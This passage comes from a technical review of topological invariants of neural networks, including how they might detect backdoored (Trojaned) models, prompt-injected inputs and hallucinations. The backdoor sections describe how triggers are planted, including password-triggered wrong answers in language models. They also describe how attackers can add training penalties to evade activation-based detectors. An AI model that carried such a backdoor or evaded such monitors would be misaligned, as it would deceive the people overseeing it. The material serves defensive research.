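where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, bⱼ is a bias and σ is a smooth function that squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. No neuron connects to itself. After the third step, an output neuron computes a weighted sum of the final states and answers 1 if the result is high enough. Talpir and Schneidman trained each network on all 16 inputs from ten random starting points, and counted a function as solved if any run got every answer right. The experiment therefore measures whether a wiring can represent a function and whether training can find the right weights. It does not measure generalisation to new inputs.

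Most networks solved only a few functions, although they often came close on many others. Networks with more connections generally did better, but some sparse networks outperformed denser ones. Networks that did well for their density tended to contain 2-cycles (reciprocal pairs) or 3-cycles. They were often minimal for the functions they solved, meaning that removing any connections left a network that could not solve the same function. Sinks, here neurons with no outgoing connections at all, lowered performance.

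Talpir and Schneidman then trained a small feedforward network to predict the share of functions that each wiring can solve. The number of connections alone gave poor predictions. Adding the numbers of 2-cycles and 3-cycles gave most of the accuracy possible with the full list of connections. Counts of all 16 possible three-neuron patterns gave nearly perfect predictions.

The predictor was trained on a random half of the 4,096 graphs and tested on the other half. But only 218 of the graphs are different once relabelled copies are counted as the same, so almost every graph in the test half has a copy in the training half. The result therefore shows how well the counts explain differences among these graphs. Predicting the ability of an unfamiliar wiring would be a harder test, and would require keeping every copy of some graphs out of the training half.

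### Why short cycles help

Part of the advantage of cycles comes from the timing of the experiment. The input affects only the starting state, and the output neuron receives only the state after three steps. An input can therefore influence the answer only if a route of exactly three connections begins at its neuron. The route may revisit neurons. A sink has no outgoing connections, so the network loses its input at the first step.

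This loss is severe because 64,594 of the 65,536 functions depend on all four inputs. A four-neuron network with a sink can respond to at most three inputs, so it can compute at most 256 functions, or 0.4%. Every acyclic network has a sink, so any four-neuron network that computes more than 256 must contain a directed cycle. Talpir and Schneidman suggest that cycles act as a short-term memory, which fits this explanation. They also found that allowing neurons to connect to themselves improved the performance of three-neuron networks.

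To compute most functions, the network must combine inputs inside its recurrent part as well as keep them. In a single cycle through all four neurons, each neuron ends up with information about only one input, and the output neuron can only compare a weighted sum of the neurons' values with a threshold. At most 1,882 functions, about 3%, have this form.

### Cycle counts or Betti numbers?

The 2-cycles and 3-cycles that predict ability are not directed cliques, but they add to β₁ unless directed triangles fill them. Betti numbers might therefore predict ability too, but to be useful they would have to predict it better than cycle counts do.

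The fully connected four-neuron network shows why β₁ alone would be a poor predictor. It can compute essentially every function, and it contains six 2-cycles and eight 3-cycles, but its 24 directed triangles fill all the loops, so β₁ = 0. It has nine holes, all of dimension 3, and its Euler characteristic is 4 − 12 + 24 − 24 = −8. A network with one reciprocal pair and two unconnected neurons has β₁ = 1, although it responds to only two inputs and can compute at most 16 functions.

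Networks with the same ability can also have different Betti numbers. The four-neuron diamond from the first section has β₁ = 1. A second network, with connections a → b, b → c, a → c and a → d, is a filled triangle with one extra connection, so it has β₁ = 0. Both networks have four connections. Neither has a directed cycle or a route of three connections, so both can give only a constant answer in this experiment.

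These examples do not rule out a useful combination of Betti numbers. Talpir and Schneidman did not compute Betti numbers, but it would be easy to compute them for all 218 graphs and check whether they improve on the three counts.

### Larger networks with controls

Without extra neurons to help with the computation, performance fell sharply as the networks grew. Even with every possible connection, networks of five neurons learned only a small share of the functions Talpir and Schneidman sampled, and networks of six or more learned almost none. Adding interneurons, extra neurons that receive no input themselves, greatly improved the results.

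Talpir and Schneidman used these larger networks to test whether cycles help at a fixed density. Each network had ten input neurons, 10 to 100 neurons in total, and 5% to 25% of the possible connections. For each combination of size and density, they trained 100 networks of each kind on the same 100 random functions of ten inputs and compared the average accuracy.

| Kind of network | Construction | Result |
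|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Connections chosen independently | Accuracy rose with size and density |
| Acyclic | All connections follow one order | Poor at every size and density |
| Acyclic with strong inputs | As above, but connections from input neurons are the last to go | Better than other acyclic networks, but worse than uniform random ones over much of the range |
| High reach without 3-cycles | Replaces connections in 3-cycles with ones that let signals reach more neurons within three steps | Poor, often worse than acyclic networks |
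| Extra 3-cycles | Adds connections that complete 3-cycles | Better than uniform random networks, except in the largest and densest cases |

The last exception makes sense, because uniform random networks of that size already contain many 3-cycles. The expected number is N(N − 1)(N − 2)p³/3 for N neurons and connection probability p, which gives about 0.3 for 20 neurons at 5% density and about 555 for 80 neurons at 15%.

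Density can't explain these differences, but other properties might. The high-reach network is meant to show that cycles do more than spread signals. However, reach includes any neuron that a signal can get to in one, two or three connections, while the output depends only on routes of exactly three. Building this network removes 3-cycles but not reciprocal pairs or longer cycles, and it also changes how many connections each neuron has.

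Sinks, which are neurons with no outgoing connections, are another possible explanation. In a uniform random network of 20 neurons at 5% density, about 38% of the neurons are expected to be sinks. Every neuron on a 3-cycle has at least one outgoing connection, so adding 3-cycles probably leaves fewer sinks. Extra cycles helped most in sparse networks, where sinks are most common. A control with the same number of sinks, or the same number of connections to and from each neuron, would show whether the cycles themselves matter.

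Reservoir computing also suits this question because the recurrent connections keep their initial weights and training changes only the weights that read out the answer. In 2024, researchers compared reservoirs with ring, lattice and random wiring on working memory, perceptual decisions and the prediction of a chaotic time series, and used directed cliques to look for links between wiring and performance. But these types of wiring differ in many ways besides their cliques. Simple rings of more than three neurons and square lattices have no triangles. Isolating the effect of cliques would require reservoirs of the same type and density with different clique counts.

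### Which training regimes have researchers compared?

The best evidence is for differences between stages of training. In Corneanu and colleagues' experiments, undirected invariants distinguished underfitting, good generalisation and overfitting. Simpler measures can also reveal stages. In *Nonlinear reconfiguration of network edges, topology and information content*, Shine, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a shallow feedforward network to recognise handwritten digits and used ordinary network measures and information theory to identify three phases of learning.

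The evidence on regularisation, which changes the training procedure to discourage overfitting, is weaker. Ballester and colleagues report that several kinds of regularisation raised neural persistence, though this could reflect a change in the variance of the weights. They also report that Watanabe and Yamana found more short-lived loops in convolutional image classifiers as they increased dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Neither result depends on the direction of connections, nor does Tang and colleagues' comparison of real and shuffled labels.

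The only evidence on directed invariants during learning comes from Muller and colleagues' agents and the simulated plasticity in rat cortex. Nobody appears to have used these invariants to compare artificial networks trained on real labels with those trained on shuffled labels to the same training error, or to compare networks trained with different learning rates or optimisation methods. Nobody seems to have used them to compare supervised and reinforcement learning on the same architecture, or a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version, either.

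## Could the invariants flag a backdoor or other abnormal structure?

A backdoor, often called a Trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In an image classifier, the attacker usually plants it by adding a small pattern to some of the training images and mislabelling them. In an example from *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker puts a white λ in the corner of some handwritten 9s and labels them 0. The trained model still reads ordinary 9s correctly but reads marked 9s as 0s, so tests on ordinary images don't reveal the backdoor.

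There is some reason to expect a backdoor to leave a trace inside the network, because the trigger has to override whatever else the image contains. Neurons in the first few layers can recognise a small pattern, and some neurons near the output must then depend strongly on those early neurons. Language models can show a related effect in their attention heads, the components that determine which words influence which. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that certain heads in backdoored models consistently focus on the trigger words and override the context.

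A defender usually doesn't know the trigger or which neurons respond to it, and the neurons of separately trained models do not correspond to each other. An invariant would avoid both problems if its values differed measurably between backdoored and clean models.

### Loops between shallow and deep layers

In their 2021 experiments on small image classifiers, Zheng and colleagues built an undirected activity graph. They recorded each neuron's activation on a set of images and calculated the correlation ρ between every pair of neurons, whether or not the network connects them. The distance between two neurons is 1 − ρ, which is 0 for neurons that always rise and fall together, 1 for uncorrelated neurons and 2 for exact opposites. The filtration adds the closest pairs first.

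A small example shows how a shortcut could produce a loop. Take four neurons a, b, c and d in successive layers, with distance defined as one minus correlation. Suppose neighbours have a correlation of 0.6, a and c have 0.3, as do b and d, and a and d have only 0.1. No open loop forms at any distance, because triangles fill any loop as soon as a new pair completes it. If the correlation between a and d rises to 0.6, as it might with a trigger that links early and late layers, the four strongly correlated pairs form a loop at distance 0.4. It stays open until the other two pairs enter at 0.7.

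In their main comparison, Zheng and colleagues trained 70 ResNet-18 networks on ordinary handwritten digits and 70 on digits with a backdoor. Both groups classified ordinary test images about equally well, but two topological features differed at the 1% significance level. The backdoored models had a lower average death time for connected pieces, and their longest-lasting loop persisted longer.

The first of these results involves very little topology. As in the weight filtrations, the pairs of neurons that join separate pieces form a spanning tree, so a lower average death time only means that the correlations along this tree are stronger. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a backdoored network uses spare capacity to learn the trigger, and that more of its neurons are therefore active and correlated.

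The choice of images could also produce much of this difference. All 140 networks received the backdoored training set, which mixes ordinary and triggered images. A clean network doesn't respond to the trigger, but in a backdoored network the trigger can change many neurons' activations at once. Suppose two otherwise uncorrelated neurons each have variance 1, and a trigger in a fifth of the images raises both activations by 2.5 standard deviations. The trigger adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 2.5² = 1 to their covariance and to each neuron's variance, so their correlation rises from 0 to 1/2. The comparison shows that backdoored networks react to their triggers in a way that persistent homology can measure, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger could not repeat the comparison.

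To look for shortcuts, Zheng and colleagues measured how many layers apart the two neurons in a pair were, this time using only triggered images. The 1,000 pairs in each model that joined separate pieces at the greatest distances spanned more layers in the backdoored models (p < 0.001). They also averaged the longest span in each of the 500 most persistent loops and found a weaker difference (p = 0.017). Only about 10 of the 70 backdoored models had long shortcuts in their most persistent loops. A loop's location also depends partly on the algorithm, since many loops can surround the same hole.

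Zheng and colleagues also proved that a backdoor can change the persistence diagram in a constructed example. The data form four clusters at the corners of a square. The correct label depends on whether a point is on the left or the right, and the trigger moves the point from the bottom row to the top. The backdoor labels reverse the left–right rule in one row, so the network has to combine both coordinates, as in XOR. For networks with two hidden layers of four on/off neurons, they proved that there is an accurate clean network and an accurate backdoored one whose diagrams for loops have a bottleneck distance (the largest gap between matched points) of at least 0.9. The theorem does not show that training would produce these two networks, or that every backdoored network differs from every clean one.

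A second theorem shows that, with enough inputs, the estimated diagram is close to the one that unlimited inputs of the same kind would give. The number of inputs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary images lead to the same diagram as triggered ones.

### Detection without the trigger

For a more realistic test, Zheng and colleagues assumed that the defender has only a few clean images for each model. They changed one pixel or small patch at a time and used all the altered images to estimate the correlations. The two topological features still differed between clean and backdoored models. The team then trained a small neural network to classify models from 12 topological features. The defender therefore needs other models already labelled as clean or backdoored, but no triggered images for the suspect model.

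The table gives the detector's accuracy and its AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs. TrojAI was a US government research programme on backdoors, and the models from its competition classify artificial traffic signs.

| Data and network | Accuracy | AUC | Best AUC among the other methods |
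|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 85% | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Digits, ResNet-18 | 87% | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93% | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 84% | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| TrojAI, ResNet | 77% | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| TrojAI, DenseNet | 62% | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The detector did very well on the models that Zheng and colleagues trained, whose triggers all had the same shape. It did less well on the TrojAI models, whose triggers were random polygons. On the TrojAI DenseNets, an older method was slightly more accurate than the detector, at 63%.

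On the digits and photographs, the other methods included a classifier that used the correlation matrix directly. Because it scored lower, Zheng and colleagues conclude that topology captures something that is not apparent from inspecting the matrix. However, this classifier depends on the arbitrary numbering of neurons, as do the matrix norms in the study by Pérez-Fernández and colleagues. A better baseline would use the average correlation or the sorted list of all correlations.

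### What direction could add

Correlation has no direction, so a directed version of this graph would need another way to orient its edges. The simplest rule is to point each edge between layers from the earlier layer to the later one, and to orient edges within a layer by some fixed order. The graph is then acyclic, so its directed flag complex has the same Betti numbers as the undirected complex, for the reason given in the section on wiring and weights, and the detector's scores would not change.

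Path homology could give a more specific signal. In the four-neuron example, the strong pairs become a → b → c → d and the shortcut a → d. The two-step paths (a, b, c) and (b, c, d) cannot fill the loop, because their boundaries contain the missing connections a → c and b → d, which do not cancel. Path homology therefore counts one hole. It counts none in the diamond from the first section, which has two parallel two-step routes from a to d. Directed flag complexes have one loop in both cases. Path homology would therefore detect a shortcut past two layers but not count ordinary parallel routes of this kind, which is closer to what Zheng and colleagues were looking for. The arbitrary order within layers could affect the result, though, so it would be safer to leave out connections between neurons in the same layer.

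Another approach could use graphs with cycles, with arrows derived from ablation or transfer entropy, as in the experiments of Bleher and of Peek and colleagues. Nobody appears to have tested either path homology or a cyclic graph on backdoored networks. Any such test should include the length of each shortcut as a simple control, because it can be calculated from layer numbers alone.

### Simpler signals in the weights

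Some backdoors leave a trace that requires neither topology nor any images. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, looked only at the last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. A training example changes the row for class i by

η (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) z,

where η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 if the example has label i and 0 otherwise, ŷᵢ is the predicted probability of that class, and z contains the activations of the last hidden layer. These activations are never negative in a ReLU network. A row's weights can therefore rise only on examples with its own label. If the trigger works on every class, the target class's row also rises on triggered images from all the other classes, so its average weight should stand out.

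To detect this, Fields and colleagues divide the gap between the two highest row averages by the range of all the averages. If five classes have averages of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.05, for example, the result is 0.04/0.07, or about 0.57. They tested the method on 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI models. For polygon triggers, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. For triggers that apply a colour filter to the whole image, the paper's text reports 2% missed and 9% wrongly flagged, but its table reports 16.3% missed, with the same 9% wrongly flagged. Fields and colleagues set the thresholds using the same models on which they measured the errors.

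This signal depends on the total weight arriving at an output neuron, so it uses direction but not cliques or holes. It is limited because the target row would gain much less weight when the attacker relabels images from only one class, as in the digit and photograph models of Zheng and colleagues. The two methods may therefore suit different attacks, and their published scores come from different sets of models.

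*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that detects trojans from ordinary statistics of the weights. Its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 across seven competition rounds, which included malware detection, language tasks and reinforcement learning. Detection became harder as models grew. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that changes a model's answers, was arguably the most successful approach overall, but it needs much more computation.

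They tested the value of ignoring neuron order by sorting the weights in each layer before classification, which removes all information about the weights' positions. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers trained from random starting weights, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a set of traffic-sign classifiers. But it hurt results for models fine-tuned from a shared pretrained network, lowering the AUC for one ResNet set from 1.0 to 0.80. Fine-tuned models keep roughly the same neurons in the same positions, so those positions carry useful information. Betti numbers also discard this information, so they might be a poor choice for checking fine-tuned models.

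Simple statistics also work well on adapters, small sets of weights added to a language model to change its behaviour. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe each adapter by 20 numbers, most of which measure how concentrated its weight changes are in a few directions. For each of three model families, they trained a detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and it correctly classified all 100 new adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation of clean and backdoored adapters, using only the size of the weight changes. A topological detector for adapters would have to improve on these results, perhaps by finding backdoors that the simple statistics miss.

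### Adversarial inputs and other anomalies

Much topological work on anomalies looks for unusual inputs instead of unusual models. An adversarial input contains a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a model give a wrong answer. *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017) built a graph for each input from how the network processed it, and found that the most persistent loops had a different structure for adversarial inputs. *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used similar graphs to study how such inputs exploit what a network has learned.

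More recent studies apply the idea to other anomalies. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses persistent homology of activation graphs to identify inputs unlike the training data, and *HalluZig* (2026) uses a related method on attention to detect false statements by language models. To detect inputs that trigger a backdoor, *TED++* (2025) follows each input's position relative to others from layer to layer. This method is described as topological, but it does not count holes, and it needs at least two clean examples of every class. *TED-LaST* (2025) strengthens the approach against attackers who design their training data to make clean and triggered inputs much harder to separate.

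*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on language models. It covers six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters under prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. Each input gives one point, the model's internal representation of the last token. The researchers computed persistent homology for clouds of 4,096 points, with each cloud drawn from either clean or injected inputs. In most models and layers, the injected inputs gave fewer loops, which appeared at larger distances and lasted longer. A simple classifier separated the two kinds of cloud perfectly.

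The method would be less useful as an alarm than that score suggests, because it classifies thousands of inputs at once. On one of the six models, a linear classifier given only a single input was at least 99.5% accurate in every layer tested. Fay and colleagues also drew 64 clouds for each kind of input, or 262,144 points per kind, from a dataset of about 62,000 inputs, so the test clouds must share many inputs with the training clouds and are not independent of them.

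They also trained two models to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a password, a form of backdoor. Persistent homology again separated prompts with and without the password, but the pattern was less consistent. In Llama 3 8B, loops appeared at larger distances without the password in all five layers studied. In Mistral 7B, this was true of the first two layers and reversed in the other three. The experiment only compared prompts within each backdoored model, so it cannot show whether either model would look abnormal beside a clean one. Extra words in a prompt can also change a model's representations without a backdoor, so a control would give the password to an ordinary model.

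*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested several detectors on backdoored language models. Those that use activations reached an AUC above 0.94 once a model had learned a simple trigger well. But an attacker can sometimes defeat these detectors by adding a training penalty that makes triggered and clean activations harder to tell apart. Topological features of the same activations could have the same weakness. However, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a penalty designed to hide the backdoor from that paper's detector made the backdoor difficult to learn.

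### What a usable alarm needs

An alarm needs a reference set of normal models with the same architecture, because width, depth and training data all affect the invariants. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the model family affected an adapter's statistics more than a backdoor did, and they had to fit a separate detector for each family. The reference set should also include unusual but harmless models, such as ones trained on unbalanced data or fine-tuned for a narrow task. Otherwise the alarm may flag harmless models just because they are unusual.

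The reference models must be trained from different seeds, because the spread of their scores determines the false-alarm rate. Suppose the defender flags any model that scores higher than all N normal reference models. By the same ranking argument as for null models, this rule flags a new normal model with probability 1/(N + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 5% requires 19 reference models. The score should also stay nearly the same when the defender uses different clean images or a different sample of neurons.

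The alarm needs to be tested on kinds of backdoor it wasn't trained on. The detector for adapters was trained and tested on the same two triggers, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". Reese and colleagues describe a harder test on classifiers for images of clothing, in which the training and test triggers had different patterns. Sorted weights still gave an AUC of up to 0.99. But both triggers were image patterns, so the test gives little evidence about attacks that alter weights directly or are triggered by the meaning of a sentence. The tests should also include attackers who know how the alarm works.

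Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1% of models have a backdoor, and that the alarm detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, which requires 109 reference models under the ranking method. Many published tests use equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, so their accuracy figures don't reflect this problem. Even if a test raises no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. At that rate, if 1% of adapters had a backdoor and the test caught all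 of them, only about 15% of its alarms would be correct.

An alarm could still help decide which models to examine more closely. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 77% of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. Two tests based on the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes, so it would be better to combine a topological score with a search for the trigger.

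An abnormal score does not show harmful intent. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" Trojans by learning accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit these even though nobody planted them. A model with a normal score may still be unsafe, because it may have a kind of backdoor the test cannot detect, or share a harmful behaviour with every reference model, which would make that behaviour look normal. A verdict can also fail to separate backdoored models from clean ones. In Tanveer's *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the scanner labelled four of five backdoored language models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models.

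## Can the invariants be computed for networks the size of language models?

The two main experiments that applied directed invariants to trained networks used very small networks. Bleher's have seven or eight hidden neurons, and the spiking networks have 64. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model from 2024, has 14,336 ordinary neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in all. Counting cliques may be feasible at that size, but Betti numbers are much harder to compute. The computation needed for either depends on how many connections the graph contains.

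### Counting cliques and finding holes

Flagser, a program by Lütgehetmann and colleagues, does both jobs. It takes a list of directed connections, with optional weights for a filtration. To list the cliques, it starts from one neuron v₀ and finds every neuron v₁ that v₀ connects to. For each v₁, it finds the neurons that complete a triangle by receiving connections from both v₀ and v₁. It then looks for neurons that receive connections from all three neurons in a triangle, and continues this way until no neuron qualifies. Every clique has exactly one source, so the search finds each clique once, and different processors can handle different starting neurons. To count the cliques, Flagser needs to keep only the graph in memory.

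Betti numbers take more memory because they depend on the ranks of large matrices. For β₁, one matrix has a column for every connection and a row for every triangle, with a non-zero entry wherever the connection is a face of the triangle. Flagser processes the columns in order. If a column and an earlier one have their last non-zero entries in the same row, Flagser adds a multiple of the earlier column to cancel the entry. It repeats this until the column is all zeros or no earlier column has its last non-zero entry in the same row. These additions tend to fill sparse columns with new entries, which slows down later steps. The rank is the number of non-zero columns left at the end.

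| Network | Points | Connections | Density | Time to count cliques | Time for Betti numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google+ users | 23,600 | 39,200 | 0.007% | 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Worm *C. elegans* | 279 | 2,194 | 2.8% | 0.02 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Jazz musicians | 198 | 2,742 | 7.0% | 50 seconds | 10.7 hours |
| Rat cortex model | 31,300 | 7.8 million | 0.8% | 24 seconds | 12.3 hours (approximate) |
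| Uniform random graph | 31,300 | 7.9 million | 0.8% | 15 seconds | 1.5 hours (approximate) |

The number of points in a network is a poor guide to how long its Betti numbers take to compute. The jazz network has fewer points than the worm's and only 25% more connections, but its Betti numbers took over 300,000 times as long, presumably because it contains far more large cliques.

For the two largest networks, Flagser skipped any column that needed more than 100,000 additions. Skipping a column changes the rank by at most one, so the number of skipped columns limits the error. In the rat model, this gave β₂ ≈ 15.0 million, correct to within 5%, and β₃ ≈ 5.0 million, correct to within 14%. The early brain studies could not compute these two Betti numbers. The true error is often much smaller than the limit. In a test on a smaller graph with β₁ = 3,321, skipping columns after ten additions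 gave an error of 65, while the limit was 192,638. But Flagser skipped about four times as many columns for the rat model as for the random graph, so the approximation could bias comparisons between networks.

Counting only the cliques is feasible for much larger graphs. A modified version of Flagser counted the cliques in a model with 1.7 million neurons and 1.1 billion connections in 7.5 hours, using 256 processors. Counting those in a model of one mouse brain region took five days on 512 processors, although the model has only 64,000 neurons. It contains cliques of dimension up to 21, including more than a trillion of dimension 11.

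In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a shared vector called the residual stream, which all later layers read. Every neuron can influence every neuron in later layers, so the density of the graph depends on the threshold for keeping a connection. At the rat model's density of 0.8%, a random graph with as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B would have about 50 billion triangles. Storing one eight-byte number for each would take 400 gigabytes. A threshold that left each neuron with only 250 outgoing connections, as in the rat model, would reduce the expected number of triangles to about 15 million, which is easy to count. But it would discard about 99.9% of the possible connections between layers, and a trained network may have many more cliques than a random one.

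Bleher's complexes take far more computation to build, because each candidate clique needs its own ablation test. With N neurons and cliques of dimension up to k, the number of candidates can grow as N^(k+1). For 459,000 neurons, there are about 2 × 10¹¹ candidate connections and 10¹⁷ candidate triangles. At a million tests per second, testing the connections would take two and a half days and testing the triangles about 3,000 years. These are upper limits, since the method tests a triangle only if its connections have passed. Bleher suggests that restricting the candidates further might make the method feasible for larger networks.

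### Sampling neurons and analysing neighbourhoods

Sampling neurons makes the graph smaller, but large cliques are less likely to survive than small ones. If each neuron has a 10% chance of being selected, a triangle survives with probability 1 in 1,000 and an eight-neuron clique with probability 1 in 100 million. Dividing the sample's clique count by the survival probability gives the right answer on average, but most samples would contain no large cliques.

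Even this correction fails for Betti numbers, because removing a neuron can create a hole or destroy one. Take the four-neuron diamond from the first section and add a fifth neuron that connects to the other four. The new triangles fill the loop, so β₁ = 0. A sample of four of these five neurons has β₁ = 1 if it omits the fifth neuron and β₁ = 0 otherwise.

In their study of the generalisation gap, Ballester and colleagues favoured the most active neurons when sampling. These neurons may matter most to the network's output, but different inputs could activate different neurons. Two tasks could then give different counts just because the sampled neurons differ.

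One can also analyse each neuron's neighbourhood separately, as Egas Santander and colleagues did in cortex. This still gives the correct clique counts. For example, each triangle appears in the neighbourhoods of its three neurons, so one can count the triangles that contain each central neuron, add up the counts and divide by three. But this method misses larger holes. No neighbourhood in the diamond contains all four neurons, so none contains the loop.

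In a feedforward network, a neighbourhood that includes its central neuron never has holes. The central neuron forms a larger clique with every clique of its neighbours, and these larger cliques fill any holes among the neighbours. The analysis must therefore leave out the central neuron to find holes.

### Attention heads as points

Llama 3.1 8B has only 1,024 attention heads, so a graph of heads is much smaller than a graph of neurons. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, drew such a graph from the model's weights. The strength of the connection from head A to head B measures how well A's output matches what B reads from the residual stream. It is the sum of three terms, one of which is

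‖M_A M_B‖,

where M_A and M_B are the matrices that turn each head's input into its output, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The other two terms measure A's influence on where B directs its attention. Each M is a product of two weight matrices. Multiplying one of them by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves M unchanged, so this graph avoids one form of the rescaling problem that affects raw weights.

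Li and colleagues did not count cliques or compute Betti numbers, but Flagser could process this graph directly once a threshold removed the weaker connections. Without a threshold, every head connects to all heads in later layers, so a clique is any nonempty set of heads with at most one per layer. With 32 layers of 32 heads, the graph has 33³² − 1 cliques, or about 4 × 10⁴⁸, and 31³² holes, all of dimension 31, regardless of the weights. It has about 163 million triangles, but keeping the strongest 5% of connections would leave only about 20,000 if connections survived independently. Because the graph is acyclic, an undirected analysis would give the same Betti numbers.

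A graph of attention heads can contain information about what the heads do. Li and colleagues grouped the heads in GPT-2 small by their correlated activity on ordinary text, then compared the groups with seven known roles in a published circuit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement was about 0.4, compared with 0.17 when they shuffled the roles and 0.05 for a network with random weights. They did not use direction or cliques, and they left out the neurons between the attention layers.

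In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) included those neurons by treating each layer's block of them as a single point. They did not use topological invariants, but trained a neural network to predict which connections belong to a circuit. On 16 test cases with known circuits, the median AUC was 0.946, and it fell only to 0.926 when the predictor could not pass information along the graph. The arrangement of the connections therefore added little to what the predictor could learn from each connection separately.

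### Attention graphs

The points can also be tokens, the words or parts of words in a text. For each head, the attention weight wᵢⱼ measures how much the new representation of token i draws on token j, and the weights for each i add up to 1. The attention graph has a connection j → i if wᵢⱼ is at least a chosen threshold. Its size depends on the length of the text rather than the size of the model, but each head produces a separate graph for each text. These graphs' invariants describe how the model processes a particular text rather than how its neurons connect.

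Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, used these graphs to detect machine-written text. They ran each text through BERT, an early language model, and computed several features of the graphs. Some use direction: the number of connections, the number of directed cycles, the number of strongly connected components (groups of tokens that can reach one another along the arrows), and the graph's distance from fixed patterns, such as one where every token draws only on the token before it. The features based on Betti numbers and persistent homology ignore direction.

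A simple classifier using all the features distinguished web pages from text by GPT-2 small with 87.7% accuracy. A fully trained BERT classifier reached 88.7%, and one based on word frequencies reached 68.1%. The total lifetime of the connected pieces, which depends only on the weights along a spanning tree, gave 82% by itself. The distances from fixed patterns alone gave 85.4%, and the features from undirected persistent homology alone gave 84.2%. These two sets of features differ in more than direction, so the comparison doesn't show whether direction helped. For product reviews and news articles, where the machine-written texts came from other models, no method exceeded 64%.

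More recently, *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) used attention graphs to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a language model. The method ignores direction and sets the distance between two tokens to 1 − w, where w is the attention weight. It treats all prompt tokens as already connected and computes the smallest total distance needed to attach every response token to them. The score is the average over at most ten heads, chosen using labelled examples. For Mistral-7B, the AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.96 across five datasets, and the score matched or beat all eight other methods on four of the datasets.

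This score uses connected pieces but no loops. Linking each response token to the earlier token it draws on most would also attach the whole response to the prompt, so the total length of those links is an upper limit on the score before averaging. The links' total length would be a useful baseline because computing it requires no topology.

*HalluZig* does use loops. It averages the attention weights over all heads in a layer, keeps a fixed share of the strongest, and tracks how loops appear and disappear between layers. Ordinary persistent homology only allows connections to be added, so the method goes from one layer to the next through a graph containing the connections of both. On texts from three models, the best version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.83, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for an earlier attention-based method. Because the method doesn't fill in triangles, and each layer has the same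 number of tokens and nearly the same number of connections, the number of independent loops in a layer (β₁) depends mostly on the number of separate pieces. Any further information must come from which connections persist between layers, and comparing the method with a simple count of those connections could show how much the loops add.

Accounting for edge direction could not have changed the Betti numbers in either hallucination study. The models let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so their attention graphs have no directed cycles except self-loops. In BERT, tokens can also attend to later tokens, so a directed flag complex might give different results.

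Some attention graphs have no loops to analyse. *What are you sinking?* (2025) reports β₁ = 0.00 in both early and late layers of three Pythia language models and attributes this to attention patterns centred on a few tokens. In any undirected clique complex, a token connected to all the others makes β₁ zero, because its triangles fill every loop. The complex in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) is also undirected, because it is built from the distances between its points, which are the attention patterns of whole heads.

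### Neurons or features?

A neuron may respond to several unrelated features of the input, and a single feature may involve many neurons, so cliques of neurons need not correspond to cliques of features. Suppose neurons a, b and c are in successive layers and each represents two features. The connections a → b, b → c and a → c form a directed triangle. But if each neuron's two connections involve different features, the graph of features has six points joined in three separate pairs, with no triangle.

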